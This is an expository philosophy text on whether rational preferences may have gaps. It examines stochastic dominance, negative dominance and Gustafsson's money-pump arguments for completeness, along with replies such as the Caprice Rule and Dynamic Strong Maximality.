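Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly against statewise maximality. They call an agent coin-flip indifferent between X and Y if she is indifferent between a gamble that gives X on heads and Y on tails and one that gives Y on heads and X on tails. If the student is coin-flip indifferent between A and B, she is indifferent between the plain gamble and one that gives B on heads and A on tails. The sweetened gamble is better than this second gamble however the coin lands, so by transitivity she prefers the sweetened gamble to the plain one.

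To show that she must be coin-flip indifferent between A and B, they use an outcome C that is worse than both in every respect, such as unemployment with a score of 0 on both functions. They assume that she is coin-flip indifferent between any two outcomes if one is at least as good as the other in every respect. They also assume transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which requires an agent comparing two gambles to ignore states in which both gambles give the same outcome. Their argument uses four gambles over three equally likely states.

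| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | A | B | C |
| H₂ | C | B | A |
| H₃ | B | C | A |
| H₄ | B | A | C |

1. H₁ and H₂ differ only in that A and C swap places. Since A is better than C in every respect, she is indifferent between the two gambles.
2. H₂ and H₃ differ only in that B and C swap places, so she is indifferent between them too.
3. H₃ and H₄ differ only in that A and C swap places again, so she is indifferent between them.
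4. By transitivity, she is indifferent between H₁ and H₄, which differ only in that A and B swap places. By the sure-thing principle, she is indifferent to that swap when state 3 is ruled out, which means that she is coin-flip indifferent between A and B.

A critic might object that the assumption about C merely restates stochastic dominance. Francis and Gustafsson reply that the assumption applies only to outcomes with no conflict between respects, whereas doubts about stochastic dominance arise from such conflicts. Someone who denies the assumption would have to give up nearly all reasoning from chances. A critic might also suspect that accepting the assumption requires measuring how much better A and B each are than C, which would let us compare A with B. But A and B can each be better than unemployment by amounts that don't lie on a single scale.

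The sure-thing principle is the easiest assumption to reject, and some philosophers and economists already do so because it forbids certain common attitudes to risk. But those attitudes give no reason to care about swapping A and C, so a defender of statewise maximality would need a different reason to reject the principle here.

### Negative dominance

If the student accepts stochastic dominance, she must prefer the sweetened gamble, but she need not accept everything that follows from expected multi-utility representations. Lederman proposes a weaker principle, negative dominance, under which an agent prefers one lottery to another only if she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The two outcomes need not occur in the same state, so negative dominance allows the student to prefer the sweetened gamble, since she prefers A+ to A.

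If preferences are complete, negative dominance is almost indisputable. It then amounts to the condition that if every outcome of G ranks at least as high as every outcome of H, then G ranks at least as high as H. If preferences are incomplete, negative dominance conflicts with several other principles.

Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* describes Mira, who collects both. She would like more of either, and she would give up a matchstick for a hundred marbles. But she doesn't rank gaining four matchsticks for two marbles, written (4, −2), against keeping what she has, (0, 0). Nor does she rank giving up two matchsticks for four marbles, (−2, 4), against (0, 0). Each additional marble is worth as much to her as the last, as is each additional matchstick, and she neither likes nor dislikes risk. She can play a game in which a fair coin decides which of the two trades she makes.

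On average, the game gains her one matchstick and one marble. She would certainly accept (1, 1), so it seems she should prefer the game to (0, 0). But she doesn't prefer either trade to what she has, and she has no liking for coin tosses, so Lederman asks what could explain a preference for the game. If we offered her both trades directly, she would be undecided, so it would be strange if letting a coin choose between them made her prefer to trade.

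Lederman thinks the expected value leaves out a relevant difference between gambles. A game that pays (4, 4) on heads and (−2, −2) on tails also averages (1, 1). Mira could reasonably prefer that game to (0, 0), because (4, 4) is better than what she has. In the game with the two trades, she can gain one good only by losing the other.

Negative dominance conflicts with valuing every gamble at its average, and if that were the only conflict, Lederman would keep negative dominance. But negative dominance also conflicts with independence, given the much weaker assumption that Mira is indifferent between a gamble in which only one good varies and the average of that gamble. Since she values each good linearly and is neutral about risk, this assumption is close to true by definition.

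1. Mira is indifferent between (0, 0) and an even chance of (4, 0) and (−4, 0). She is also indifferent between (0, 0) and an even chance of (0, 4) and (0, −4).
2. By independence, she is indifferent between (0, 0) and an even mixture of these two gambles, which gives her a one-quarter chance of each of the four prizes.
3. Improve two of the prizes. Replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4) and (0, −4) with (4, −4). By independence, the new gamble is better than the old one, so she prefers it to (0, 0).
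4. Group the prizes of the new gamble differently. An even chance of (0, 4) and (−4, 4) varies only the marbles or matchsticks, not both, and is equivalent to its average, (−2, 4). An even chance of (4, 0) and (4, −4) is likewise equivalent to (4, −2).
5. By independence, the new gamble is equivalent to an even chance of (−2, 4) and (4, −2). So Mira prefers the coin toss between the two trades to (0, 0), which violates negative dominance.

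Lederman shows that the conflict arises even if Mira accepts some trade-offs between the goods, as long as she leaves two suitable trades unranked. It also arises if she is averse to risk or if each additional marble matters less to her. Roughly, it is enough that she treats each gamble in a single good as equivalent to some sure amount of that good, and that the odds can be chosen to make such a gamble equivalent to any amount between its prizes.

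The same conflict arises in the student's choice between corporate law (L), poetry (P) and journalism (J). She strictly preferred a coin toss between L and P to J, although she preferred neither L nor P to J, which violates negative dominance. An agent who accepts negative dominance can therefore reject the coin argument against J, even if she can abide by the result of the toss.

An agent whose preferences are given by a set of expected utility functions can satisfy negative dominance. Suppose Mira's set contains every function that never decreases when she gains more of either good. One of these functions assigns 1 to any bundle with at least as much of both goods as (0, 0), and 0 to every other bundle. It assigns a higher value to (0, 0) than to the coin toss between the two trades, so Mira no longer prefers the toss. But with this set she can rank very little. For example, she does not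 rank (0, 0) against an even chance of winning a hundred matchsticks or losing one. A multi-utility agent cannot satisfy negative dominance if she also values gambles in a single good at their averages, as Mira originally did.

### Lederman's alternative theory

Lederman develops a theory for agents like Mira that keeps negative dominance and weakens independence. The theory includes the corrected form of stochastic dominance and an axiom that an agent is indifferent between a lottery and its average if all the lottery's outcomes are ranked against one another. The game with prizes (4, 4) and (−2, −2) meets this condition, so Mira values it at (1, 1) and prefers it to (0, 0). The coin toss between the two trades does not meet it, so she need not prefer the toss to (0, 0). Lederman proves that these conditions are consistent for an agent who ranks one bundle at least as high as another exactly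 when it contains at least as much of both goods. Independence still holds for lotteries whose outcomes are all ranked against one another.

| Position | Sweetened gamble or plain gamble | Coin toss between L and P, or J |
|---|---|---|
| The student's set {u₁, u₂} | must prefer the sweetened gamble | must prefer the toss |
| Lederman's theory | must prefer the sweetened gamble | may not prefer the toss |
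| Statewise maximality | need not prefer either | need not prefer either |

One drawback of the theory is that Mira is indifferent between what she has and each of two gambles, one for matchsticks alone and one for marbles alone, but not between what she has and a coin toss that decides which gamble she plays. The theory rejects both step 2 and step 5 of the argument, although rejecting one would be enough to avoid the conflict. Lederman thinks a better theory would reject only one, but does not know whether such a theory exists. Defenders of risk aversion usually explain failures of independence by the fact that mixing can change a gamble's worst outcome. Lederman does not see how to apply this explanation here, so these failures would need a new justification. It is also unknown whether the theory has a simple representation by utility functions, or whether a single idea can explain its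 axioms.

Francis and Gustafsson think negative dominance is the principle to reject. Suppose you have accepted a job and can choose your pay and holidays.

| Package | Salary | Days of holiday |
|---|---|---|
| sure package | $160,000 | 35 |
| mystery package, heads | $100,000 | 55 |
| mystery package, tails | $200,000 | 5 |
| average of the mystery package | $150,000 | 30 |

If you value money and holidays linearly, you would presumably prefer the sure package, because it gives you more of both than the coin flip does on average. But you might not prefer it to either package the coin could give you, and then your preferences violate negative dominance.

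As a defender of negative dominance can point out, the example only repeats the disputed judgment about Mira in a more familiar setting, but it also answers Lederman's question about what could explain her preference. You prefer the sure package because it offers more money and more holidays on average, and Mira prefers her game because it offers more marbles and more matchsticks on average. Francis and Gustafsson think that negative dominance gives unjustified importance to overall rankings of outcomes and none to the reasons behind them. The dispute is about whether these reasons can support a preference between gambles directly, or only by first supporting a preference between outcomes. If Mira has no exchange rate between the goods, her overall ranking omits much of what she cares about, and it would be odd if her preferences between gambles could depend only on that ranking. This favours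 Francis and Gustafsson, although many people will still find it strange to prefer a coin toss when they do not prefer either result.

### A dominance argument against gaps

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears use negative dominance to argue against gaps themselves in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, an earlier version of which was *Share the Sugar* (2024). They apply it to comparisons of value and combine it with a weak Pareto principle that they call personal good. This principle applies to pairs of lotteries under which everyone has the same chance of existing. If one lottery gives some people a stochastically dominant prospect for their own lives, and gives everyone else an equally good prospect, it is better overall.

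Suppose that neither law nor poetry is the better life, and that they are not equally good. A fair coin will determine which of these careers the student and her brother each have.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | student A, brother B | student B, brother A |
| Lottery 2 | student A+, brother A | student B, brother B |

Lottery 1 gives each of them an even chance of A and B. Lottery 2 gives the brother the same chances, but gives the student an even chance of A+ and B. Lottery 2 is therefore better for her and equally good for him, so by personal good it is better overall. However, an outcome with one lawyer and one poet is neither better nor worse than an outcome with two lawyers or one with two poets. If a slight pay rise for one lawyer does not change this, no outcome of lottery 2 is better than any outcome of lottery 1, so by negative dominance lottery 2 is not better.

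The argument also assumes that outcomes differing only in whether one person has life A or life B are incomparable, and that some small improvement or worsening leaves them incomparable. Both assumptions are hard for a defender of gaps to deny. The reply that two lawyers are better than a lawyer and a poet, since the student is better off and her brother is not worse off, leads to cycles just as strict statewise maximality does. It treats a gap between one person's possible lives as neutral, just as that rule treats a gap between outcomes in one state.

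Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument to other cases. If B stands for never existing, it applies to views on which adding a person with a certain kind of life makes the world neither better, worse nor equally good. If A and B stand for the lives of whole groups, it applies to gaps that arise from, for example, conflicts between total welfare and equality, even if all individual lives are comparable. They also argue that if all outcomes are ranked, so are all lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities. They show this by turning each lottery into a single outcome, assuming transitivity, stochastic dominance and that any large enough group of possible people could make up an outcome as good as a given one.

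1. Divide both lotteries into the same number of equally likely states.
2. In each lottery, replace the outcome in each state with an equally good one whose people exist in no other state. By stochastic dominance, this doesn't change the lottery's value.
3. Move all the people into one state, leaving the others empty. Each person keeps the same chance of the same life, so by personal good the value again stays the same.
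4. Each lottery now has people in only one state, so comparing the lotteries amounts to comparing two outcomes, which by assumption are ranked.

This argument is about which outcomes and lotteries are better, so it does not show that the student must rank careers for herself. It would apply to her preferences if she were choosing for both herself and her brother and wanted what was best overall.

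### Which premise to give up

A defender of gaps could reject personal good. Some egalitarians already do, because they care whether people end up equal, not only whether they have equal prospects. They might prefer a coin toss that gives two people either 1 each or 0 each to one that gives one of them slightly more than 1 and the other nothing, although the second toss is better for each. One might also doubt that a lottery can be good for someone apart from how her life turns out. Bader has told Tarsney and colleagues that he would give up personal good. But these reasons have little to do with gaps. The egalitarian reason is also weak here, since lottery 2 gives the siblings the same career in either case. Tarsney and colleagues note that one can usually choose the example so that the lottery favoured by personal good produces at least as much equality as the other.

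Tarsney and colleagues think a defender of gaps would more naturally reject negative dominance. Someone who cares fundamentally about each person's good can regard overall value as a summary that leaves out some of what matters. Gustafsson has proposed a view of this kind, on which one world can have a better quality of life than another but not be comparable with it, because their populations differ greatly in size. His rule for risky prospects satisfies personal good but violates negative dominance. A systematic theory of population ethics can also allow gaps while keeping independence. *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* (Lederman, Tarsney and Spears 2024) shows that expected multi-utility for social preferences, a Pareto principle for risky prospects and some basic axioms together characterise a family of utilitarian views.

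Schoenfield, Bales and colleagues, and Doody use a stronger, state-by-state version of negative dominance to argue that choosing the plain gamble is permissible. If negative dominance is false, so is the stronger version, and their argument fails.

Tarsney and colleagues suggest a weaker principle for other defenders of gaps, which preserves some of the appeal of negative dominance. One lottery is better than another only if, on every admissible completion of the rankings, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second, though the outcomes may differ between completions. In the siblings' case, if a completion ranks law at least as high as poetry, the two lawyers with one pay rise are better than a lawyer and a poet. If it ranks poetry higher, the two poets are better. The principle therefore allows Lottery 2 to be better. Mira's game meets the same condition if the admissible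 completions correspond to fixed exchange rates. With weight w on matchsticks and 1 − w on marbles, (4, −2) is better than (0, 0) whenever w is above 1/3, and (−2, 4) is better whenever w is below 2/3, so she prefers at least one of the trades at every rate.

The weaker principle suits people who think gaps are a kind of vagueness, because on their view it is determinate that one of the outcomes is better but indeterminate which one. It is less well suited to people who think there is no fact about how the outcomes compare, since they can appeal to complete rankings only as a device. Tarsney and colleagues conjecture that, in finite cases, the weaker principle is compatible with the assumptions that conflict with negative dominance.

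Negative dominance and personal good also conflict in infinite cases, even when all outcomes are ranked, and the weaker principle does not remove this conflict. Tarsney and colleagues construct a lottery in which every possible person who comes to exist has a two-thirds chance of a good life (+1) and a one-third chance of a bad one (−1). The bad lives always belong to the largest group, so total welfare is certain to be −1. Reversing all the signs gives a lottery in which each person has a one-third chance of a good life but total welfare is certain to be +1. Personal good favours the lottery with the negative total. If value is total welfare, both negative dominance and the weaker principle rule out that verdict. At least one of the two original principles must therefore fail in some cases, whether or not there are any gaps, so a defender of gaps gives up less by rejecting one of them in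 finite cases too.

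## The money-pump argument for completeness

The arguments about gambles involve comparing options at a single moment, while Gustafsson's argument for completeness involves a series of choices that the agent knows about in advance. It is a money-pump argument, which is meant to show that an agent's preferences would lead her to pay for something she could have kept for free.

### Pumps for cyclic preferences

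*Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a 1955 example of a professor who has three possible contracts. A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up brings more prestige for slightly less money, but he prefers C to A because it pays much more. The dean lets him swap A for C, C for B and B for A, at $20 a swap. He ends up with A again and has lost $60.

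The professor can avoid this loss by backward induction, which means predicting his last choice and working back to the first. He would accept the last swap, so swapping C for B would lead to A−, the original contract minus the fees. He prefers C to A−, so he stops at C.

This foresight doesn't protect the professor if the offers come in a different order. He holds A, and accepting any offer ends the sequence. The dean offers A−, then B, then C. If the professor reached the last offer, he would take C rather than keep A. Refusing B would therefore leave him with C, so he would take B. Refusing A− would then leave him with B, so he takes A−, although he could have kept A by refusing every offer.

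A defender of preference gaps can accept that rational preferences have no such cycles. Gustafsson extends the argument, without assuming completeness, to any chain of weak preferences from X to Y when the agent strictly prefers Y to X. Suzumura consistency rules out exactly these cases.

He also gives a money pump for some violations of independence. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, but prefers a mixture of Y and Z to the same mixture of X and Z. She holds the mixture of Y and Z, and someone offers her a slightly worse version of it. She knows that if she refuses and the mixture yields Y, she will be able to swap Y for X and will do so. Refusing therefore amounts to holding the mixture of X and Z, so she accepts the worse version. This pump requires a strict preference between the mixtures, so it does not work if she leaves them unranked.

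Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, for the stronger form of independence that expected utility theory needs, and for continuity all assume completeness. His case for expected utility theory is therefore much weaker if no money pump works against incomplete preferences.

### The simple pump

Suppose the student holds the law contract A and a recruiter offers her swaps. The scores for income and writing are again invented.

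| Option | u₁ (income) | u₂ (writing) |
|---|---|---|
| A (law) | 6 | 2 |
| A− (law, lower pay) | 5 | 2 |
| A−− (law, still lower pay) | 4 | 2 |
| B (poetry) | 2 | 6 |
| B− (poetry, fewer free days) | 2 | 5 |

She prefers A to A− and A− to A−−, and she prefers B to B−. She does not rank any version of law against any version of poetry.

In the simple pump, which Ruth Chang described in 1997, the recruiter offers to swap the student's A for B. If she accepts, he then offers to swap B for A−. She has a gap between the options at each step, so neither swap goes against her preferences. If she makes both, she ends up with A− instead of A and has given up some of her pay for nothing.

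This pump is non-forcing, because her preferences do not require either swap. She might keep A, or take B and stop, in which case the recruiter has only exchanged one contract for another. Gustafsson agrees that this makes it a poor scheme for an exploiter. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody (2019) accepts that agents with incomplete preferences are vulnerable to money pumps, but argues that the pump for transitivity is more serious than the one for completeness.

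Gustafsson thinks the simple pump still shows something about how a rational agent with a gap would behave. He argues that the student must refuse the first swap, as follows.

1. Making both swaps is irrational, because she knowingly ends with A− when she could have kept A.
2. If an agent's beliefs and preferences are rational but her sequence of choices is not, at least one of the choices is irrational.
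3. Swapping B for A− is not irrational in itself. By then she can no longer have A, and she does not prefer B to A−.
4. So if she makes both swaps, her mistake is swapping A for B.
5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do later. So swapping A for B is irrational even if she would then keep B.

The general rule, which Gustafsson calls Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, is that an agent should not give up X for a later choice between X− and Y unless she prefers Y to X−. If the student follows this rule, she keeps A and avoids the simple pump.

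Precaution does not help if one first option leads to a choice between A− and B, and the other to a choice between A and B−. Whichever she takes, she may end up with a worse version of something she could have had. But the exploiter may again have only exchanged poetry for law, so Gustafsson does not rest his argument on this case.

### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson's main argument uses a longer sequence, in which the agent pays because of the precaution itself. The student holds A. The recruiter makes up to four offers, and the sequence ends if the student accepts one.

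| Node | Offer | If she refuses, she can expect | Gustafsson's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | A−− or B | she must accept |
| 2 | A−− | B | she may accept or refuse |
| 3 | B | A or B− | she must accept |
| 4 | B− | A, which she keeps | she may accept or refuse |

Backward induction starts at the last node.

1. At node 4 she chooses between A and B−. She has a gap between them, so neither choice is irrational.
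2. At node 3, refusing B could leave her with B−, which is worse than B, and cannot lead to anything she prefers to B. Precaution therefore requires her to take B.
3. At node 2, she expects to take B if she refuses A−−. She does not rank B against A−−, so neither choice is irrational.
4. At node 1, refusing A− could leave her with A−−, which is worse than A−, or with B, which she does not prefer to A−. Precaution therefore requires her to take A−.

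So she takes a pay cut at once, although she could have kept A by refusing every offer. Gustafsson adds that if her preference gaps also persist when the options differ slightly in money, an exploiter can run many rounds of the pump in a row and get a large payment from her at the start.

Critics of backward induction object that an agent who has already chosen irrationally has little reason to trust her later choices. Gustafsson's argument does not require such trust. He first supposes that she could reach all four nodes without choosing irrationally. But refusing B at node 3 would then be irrational, so she could not reach node 4 this way. He next supposes that she could reach node 3 without choosing irrationally. She would then take B there, and might take A−− at node 2, so refusing A− at node 1 would be irrational. Finally, he supposes that she could reach node 2 without choosing irrationally,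 but not node 3. She would then have to take A−− at node 2, and it would be irrational to refuse A− to get A−−. So she must accept A− at node 1.

A student who considered each offer on its own would not take the pay cut. She would refuse A− and A−− because she already has A, and would end with A, B or B−. The loss comes from taking precautions against her own later choices, so the argument depends on the principles behind those precautions.

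### Ten premises

Gustafsson lists ten premises, which are of four kinds.

- Gaps: his two assumptions, discussed above, that a gap survives a souring of at least one option and, if so, a souring of the other too.
- Paying: it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free. More generally, it is irrational to pass up X and then choose X−, even if keeping X was not the way to refuse all offers.
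- Connected choices: backward induction is valid at nodes that the agent can reach without irrational choices. An irrational sequence contains an irrational choice (rational decomposition). Whether a choice is rational does not depend on later choices (future-choice independence) or on parts of the decision tree that the agent can no longer reach (decision-tree separability).
- Situations: the pump is possible, and preferences are irrational if there is any possible situation in which they force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality.

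Precaution follows from decomposition, future-choice independence, separability and the broader premise about paying. Someone could instead accept precaution directly and drop the premises used only to derive it.

### Is precaution necessary?

The simplest objection is that the student can rely on herself to choose well later. If she swaps law for poetry, she can refuse the lower-paid law job when the recruiter offers it. If she knows that she always resolves gaps in favour of poetry, it seems strange that a later offer she is certain to refuse should make the swap irrational.

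Gustafsson replies that his argument for precaution does not depend on what the student believes, so it applies even if she is certain she would keep B. Her tie-breaking habit does not make taking A− irrational. The objection would succeed if breaking the habit were irrational, but then her earlier decision to follow a tie-breaking rule would affect which choices are rational at the second node, which violates separability.

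One could also reject future-choice independence and say that swapping A for B is rational if the student then keeps B, but irrational if she then takes A−. Gustafsson held a similar view in 2016, and Ralf Bader suggested much the same in 2019. Gustafsson now finds it implausible, because a fact about the future would determine whether an earlier choice was rational. The student could use the view to decide whether to swap only if she could already predict her next choice.

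Rabinowicz gives a counterexample to decomposition. Suppose the student is undecided between two complete rankings, B ≻ A ≻ A− and A ≻ A− ≻ B. Swapping A for B is acceptable on the ranking that puts poetry first, and swapping B for A− is acceptable on the ranking that puts law first. Neither ranking makes it acceptable to do both, since both put A above A−. So the sequence of swaps is irrational, even though neither swap is irrational on its own.

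Gustafsson objects that this example assumes the agent judges each swap without looking ahead. Rabinowicz suggested changing the example so that she is mistakenly confident that she will keep B. Gustafsson answers that even then, a prohibition on the sequence but not on any choice in it could not guide her, because at no point would it require her to act differently.

This is a good reason to think that some choice in the sequence is irrational, but it does not show which one. A defender of gaps can accept decomposition and say that, having given up A for B, the student should not then take A−. She would take her earlier opportunity into account at a definite moment, when the recruiter offers A−. Only separability rules out letting that opportunity affect her choice.

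### Do past options matter?

Gustafsson defends separability by comparing past options to sunk costs. When the student chooses between B and A−, she cannot get A back whichever she picks, so having once had it gives her no reason to prefer B.

Game theorists sometimes use forward induction, which interprets present choices on the assumption that past choices were rational. By this reasoning, if swapping A for B was rational, the student must keep B, because taking A− would make the earlier swap a mistake. Gustafsson replies that other players' past moves can help us predict what they will do next, but the student is making her last choice and has nothing left to predict. He also suggests that if she ends up with A−, she would regret the first swap, because she gave up A, which she prefers to A−. She has no such reason to regret the second, since she does not prefer B to A−.

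The comparison with sunk costs is convincing when an agent lets a past loss override a present preference, for example by finishing a bad meal because she has paid for it. The student has no present preference that her past choice could override, so if she keeps B because she gave up A for it, she is not choosing something she likes less.

The professor with cyclic preferences can keep A only by refusing C at the last step, although he prefers C. The student, whose preferences have gaps, can refuse all four offers in the Precaution Money Pump without ever acting against a preference. Separability is therefore much less plausible for her than for him, because it requires that an agent's past choices not settle a choice that her preferences leave open.

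Johanna Thoma's objection to money-pump arguments also separates the two cases. She distinguishes two standards of success. One is to bring about whatever the agent now prefers among the options still open, which supports backward induction. The other is to do well by her preferences over the prospects open to her at the start, which supports condemning the final loss. Thoma argues that an agent who violates independence may be unable to meet both. Gustafsson replies that being unable to meet two plausible standards is a sign of irrationality. But the student in Gustafsson's pump can meet both by ending with A, or with B if she accepts the third offer.

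### Must preferences be safe in every situation?

Few people will ever meet a recruiter who makes these four offers in this order. Richard Pettigrew objects to money-pump arguments because an agent may find such situations unlikely. Others say that bad practical results need not show irrationality. Gustafsson answers that he does not claim that gaps lead to bad results in practice. He holds that whether an agent is rational should not depend on which situation she is in, so one possible situation that forces her to choose irrationally is enough to show that her preferences are irrational.

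This principle could prove too much. Suppose an agent prefers more money to less, and someone offers her more and more money in an infinite series of swaps. She can stop at any point and keep her gains, but if she never stops, she must give it all back and pay a little extra. Each swap improves on the last, so it seems that she should accept every one and end up paying.

Gustafsson avoids this result by backward induction. If rationality required the agent to accept every later swap, accepting the first would lead to a loss, so she should refuse it. Rationality therefore cannot require her to accept every swap. She may still have to forgo a gain, because any particular stopping point seems arbitrary. He therefore treats paying for what one could have kept as a sign of irrationality, but does not treat forgoing a sure benefit as one.

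Defenders of preferential gaps can use the same distinction. A rule that keeps the student from ever paying meets Gustafsson's standard, even if it sometimes makes her miss a better option.

### Keeping what one has

One such rule, which Gerasimou adopts, is to keep what one has unless one strictly prefers an alternative. A student who follows it refuses B when she holds A and refuses A+ when she holds B, so her choices look intransitive.

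She swaps only for options she strictly prefers, so if her preferences are transitive, she can never end up with something worse than she started with. Michael Mandler argued in 2005 that an agent with incomplete preferences can make choices that look intransitive without being harmed.

The rule protects the student from loss in both the simple pump and the Precaution Money Pump, because she keeps A. But she also keeps A if the recruiter offers B and would then offer A+ for B. Accepting B would not improve her position, so she refuses it and misses the chance to get A+.

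On Gustafsson's principles, the rule is also only a habit, not a requirement of rationality. Even if the student held A at node 4, she could take B− without being irrational, so precaution would apply at node 3 whatever she expected to do. Defenders of the rule have to say that what an agent holds affects what she may rationally choose.

### The Caprice Rule

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed the Caprice Rule, which does not favour the present option. Under this rule, an agent who has turned down an option never later chooses anything she strictly disprefers to it. In the simple pump, the student may keep A or swap it for B, but if she swaps, she may not then take A−.

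In the Precaution Money Pump, the rule changes every prediction that led her to pay. If she has refused B at node 3, the rule forbids her to take B− at node 4, so she keeps A. At node 3 she may therefore either take B or refuse it and keep A. Refusing A− at node 1 now leads to A or B. She prefers A to A−, and neither A nor B is worse than A−, so the precautionary reasoning that required her to accept A− now requires her to refuse it.

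The rule never makes her act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the sequence in advance, and she uses backward induction. Suppose she turned down X to choose between Y and Z, and the rule excludes Y because she prefers X to it. She must then take Z, which goes against her preferences only if she prefers Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, she would prefer X to both Y and Z, and so would not have turned X down.

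This argument depends on foresight. Suppose she gives up A for B, but the poetry publisher unexpectedly goes bankrupt and she must choose between A− and unemployment. She prefers A to both, so the rule excludes both. The problem can also arise when she knows the risk. She might not rank A against a gamble with a 99% chance of B and a 1% chance of the choice between A− and unemployment. If she takes the gamble and is unlucky, taking A− is clearly right. A rule for uncertain choices should therefore compare plans for what to do in each contingency, rather than compare her remaining options with those she has turned down.

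### Resolute choice

In the 1990s the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice, in which an agent adopts a plan and then carries it out. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) treats the agent at different times as a series of selves who can cooperate. An earlier self can rule out some later decisions, or later selves can give some weight to its recommendations. Such cooperation lets an agent depart from expected utility theory without following a dominated strategy, but it always violates separability.

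Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how an agent might be resolute and rejects them all.

| On adopting a plan, the agent | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|
| follows it even if she prefers not to | choosing against an all-things-considered preference is irrational |
| changes her preferences to fit it | if she must change her preferences to be safe, the old ones look irrational |
| becomes unable to depart from it | she can still depart from it, and binding herself would be an extra option in the decision tree |
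| forms a second-order preference for steadfastness | this should already be part of her overall preferences |
| comes to care whether she stuck to it | having once adopted a plan is no reason to stick to it |
| follows it unless she prefers not to | if she has no preference for the plan, departing from it is not irrational |

He adds that if adopting a plan changes her preferences or binds her, an exploiter can make adopting one too expensive to be worthwhile.

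Most of these objections apply to agents who would otherwise prefer to depart from their plans, such as the professor with cyclic preferences. The student needs only the account in the last row, which Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach. Gustafsson grants that this approach would block the Precaution Money Pump if it were a requirement of rationality.

His objection concerns node 4. Suppose the student planned to keep A. She never preferred this plan to one that ends with B−, and presumably rejected the latter only because a better plan, ending with B, was available. B is no longer available at node 4, so she no longer has that reason to reject B−, and taking it is not irrational. Taking it would make her refusal of B at node 3 look like a mistake, but Gustafsson thinks this does not affect what is rational at node 4.

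This objection again assumes separability, because it assumes that the reasons for rejecting a plan no longer apply once the better alternative is gone. Someone who thinks an agent's choices should fit together can reply that the agent still has a reason to avoid B−, since taking it would leave her with a worse version of something she refused one step earlier.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) develops a rule for plans, Dynamic Strong Maximality, and proves that it avoids both losses and missed gains. He was replying to a claim that preference gaps would lead artificial agents to follow dominated strategies. Under his rule, a plan must be strongly maximal among the plans still available, and no other acceptable plan may have strictly dominated it earlier. The second condition breaks some ties between acceptable plans but never makes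 the agent choose against her preferences.

In the simple pump, the student has three plans, which lead to A, B and A−. The plan that leads to A− is worse than keeping A, so the rule excludes it at the start. It remains excluded after she swaps A for B, although she then has a gap between B and A−. In the Precaution Money Pump, the rule allows the plans that lead to A and B and excludes those that lead to A−, A−− and B−. If she can swap A for B and then B for A+, the rule excludes keeping A, so she swaps and then either keeps B or takes A+.

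Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing money pump works against her, and opportunistic if no non-forcing one does. An opportunistic agent never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain. He assumes that her preferences are Suzumura consistent and stay the same over time, that her beliefs are precise, and that she faces a decision tree with finitely many plans. Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should take later choices into account, so he gives results for several approaches.

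A myopic agent considers each choice on its own. If she has Suzumura consistent preferences and follows strong maximality, no forcing pump works against her when there is no uncertainty, because such a pump needs a cycle of weak preferences with at least one strict preference, which Suzumura consistency rules out. Non-forcing pumps still work, and in the simple pump she may end with A−.

A naive agent considers all the plans still available, picks one and starts to carry it out, without asking whether she will stick to it. Petersen proves that if she follows the new rule, any plan she finds acceptable at the start remains acceptable as she carries it out, and any continuation she later finds acceptable was acceptable at the start. So when there is no uncertainty, she can reach every strongly maximal outcome and no others. The result also holds under uncertainty if the probability of an event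 does not depend on what she plans to do after it.

A sophisticated agent predicts her later choices by backward induction. A gap makes this difficult, because her preferences do not determine what she will choose. Rabinowicz proposes splitting the problem into one version for each acceptable later choice, solving each version, and comparing the solutions. The agent then follows her plan unless she has a positive reason to depart from it. In the Precaution Money Pump, the versions yield A, A− and B. Since A is better than A−, the student can aim for A or B.

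Splitting is not always enough if preferences are intransitive. The teacher in Bradley's example ranks Ann above Bob and Bob equal with Carol, but leaves Ann and Carol unranked. Strong maximality permits only Ann when all three are available. Suppose the teacher must either choose Ann now or choose later between Bob and Carol. In the version where she would later choose Bob, she chooses Ann. In the version where she would later choose Carol, she compares only Ann and Carol. Both are acceptable, so she may end up with Carol. Petersen proves more generally that strong maximality with splitting does not guarantee opportunism.

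His own rule with backward induction and splitting does guarantee it, because it compares each plan with all the alternatives the agent had, not only with those that survived earlier steps. The guarantee holds under uncertainty even if probabilities depend on later plans, as in a game where a predictor decides whether to put money in a transparent box based on what it expects the player to do after looking inside.

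A resolute agent picks a plan at the start and carries it out, so she never follows a plan that she initially considered worse than another. Petersen regards this as the easiest case and does not give a formal proof.

These results show that gaps in an agent's preferences do not make her choices go badly if she follows a suitable rule and knows the decision tree. They do not directly refute Gustafsson, because the rule's second condition appeals to plans that are no longer available. A defender of separability can accept every theorem and reply that the student could break the rule at the last step without being irrational.

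### Comparing the costs

The table shows the outcomes possible for the student under each approach. In the last column, she can keep A or swap it for B, and if she swaps, she can then keep B or take A+. The complete ranking gives income a weight of 55%.

| Approach | Simple pump | Precaution Money Pump | Chance of A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| maximality, one choice at a time | A, B or A− | A, B or B− | A, B or A+ |
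| Gustafsson's precaution | A | A− | B or A+ |
| keeping what she has | A | A | A |
| Caprice Rule with foresight | A or B | A or B | B or A+ |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | A or B | A or B | B or A+ |
| a complete ranking | A | A | A+ |

The complete ranking needs no memory of past options and is compatible with all of Gustafsson's premises. But the student has to trade income against writing at an exact rate. At a 55% weight on income, she must choose law if poetry scores 6.8 for writing, but poetry if it scores 7. A different weight would protect her from the pumps just as well, and nothing she cares about favours either weight. The pump gives her a reason to have some complete ranking, but it does not show that her original comparison of the careers was mistaken.

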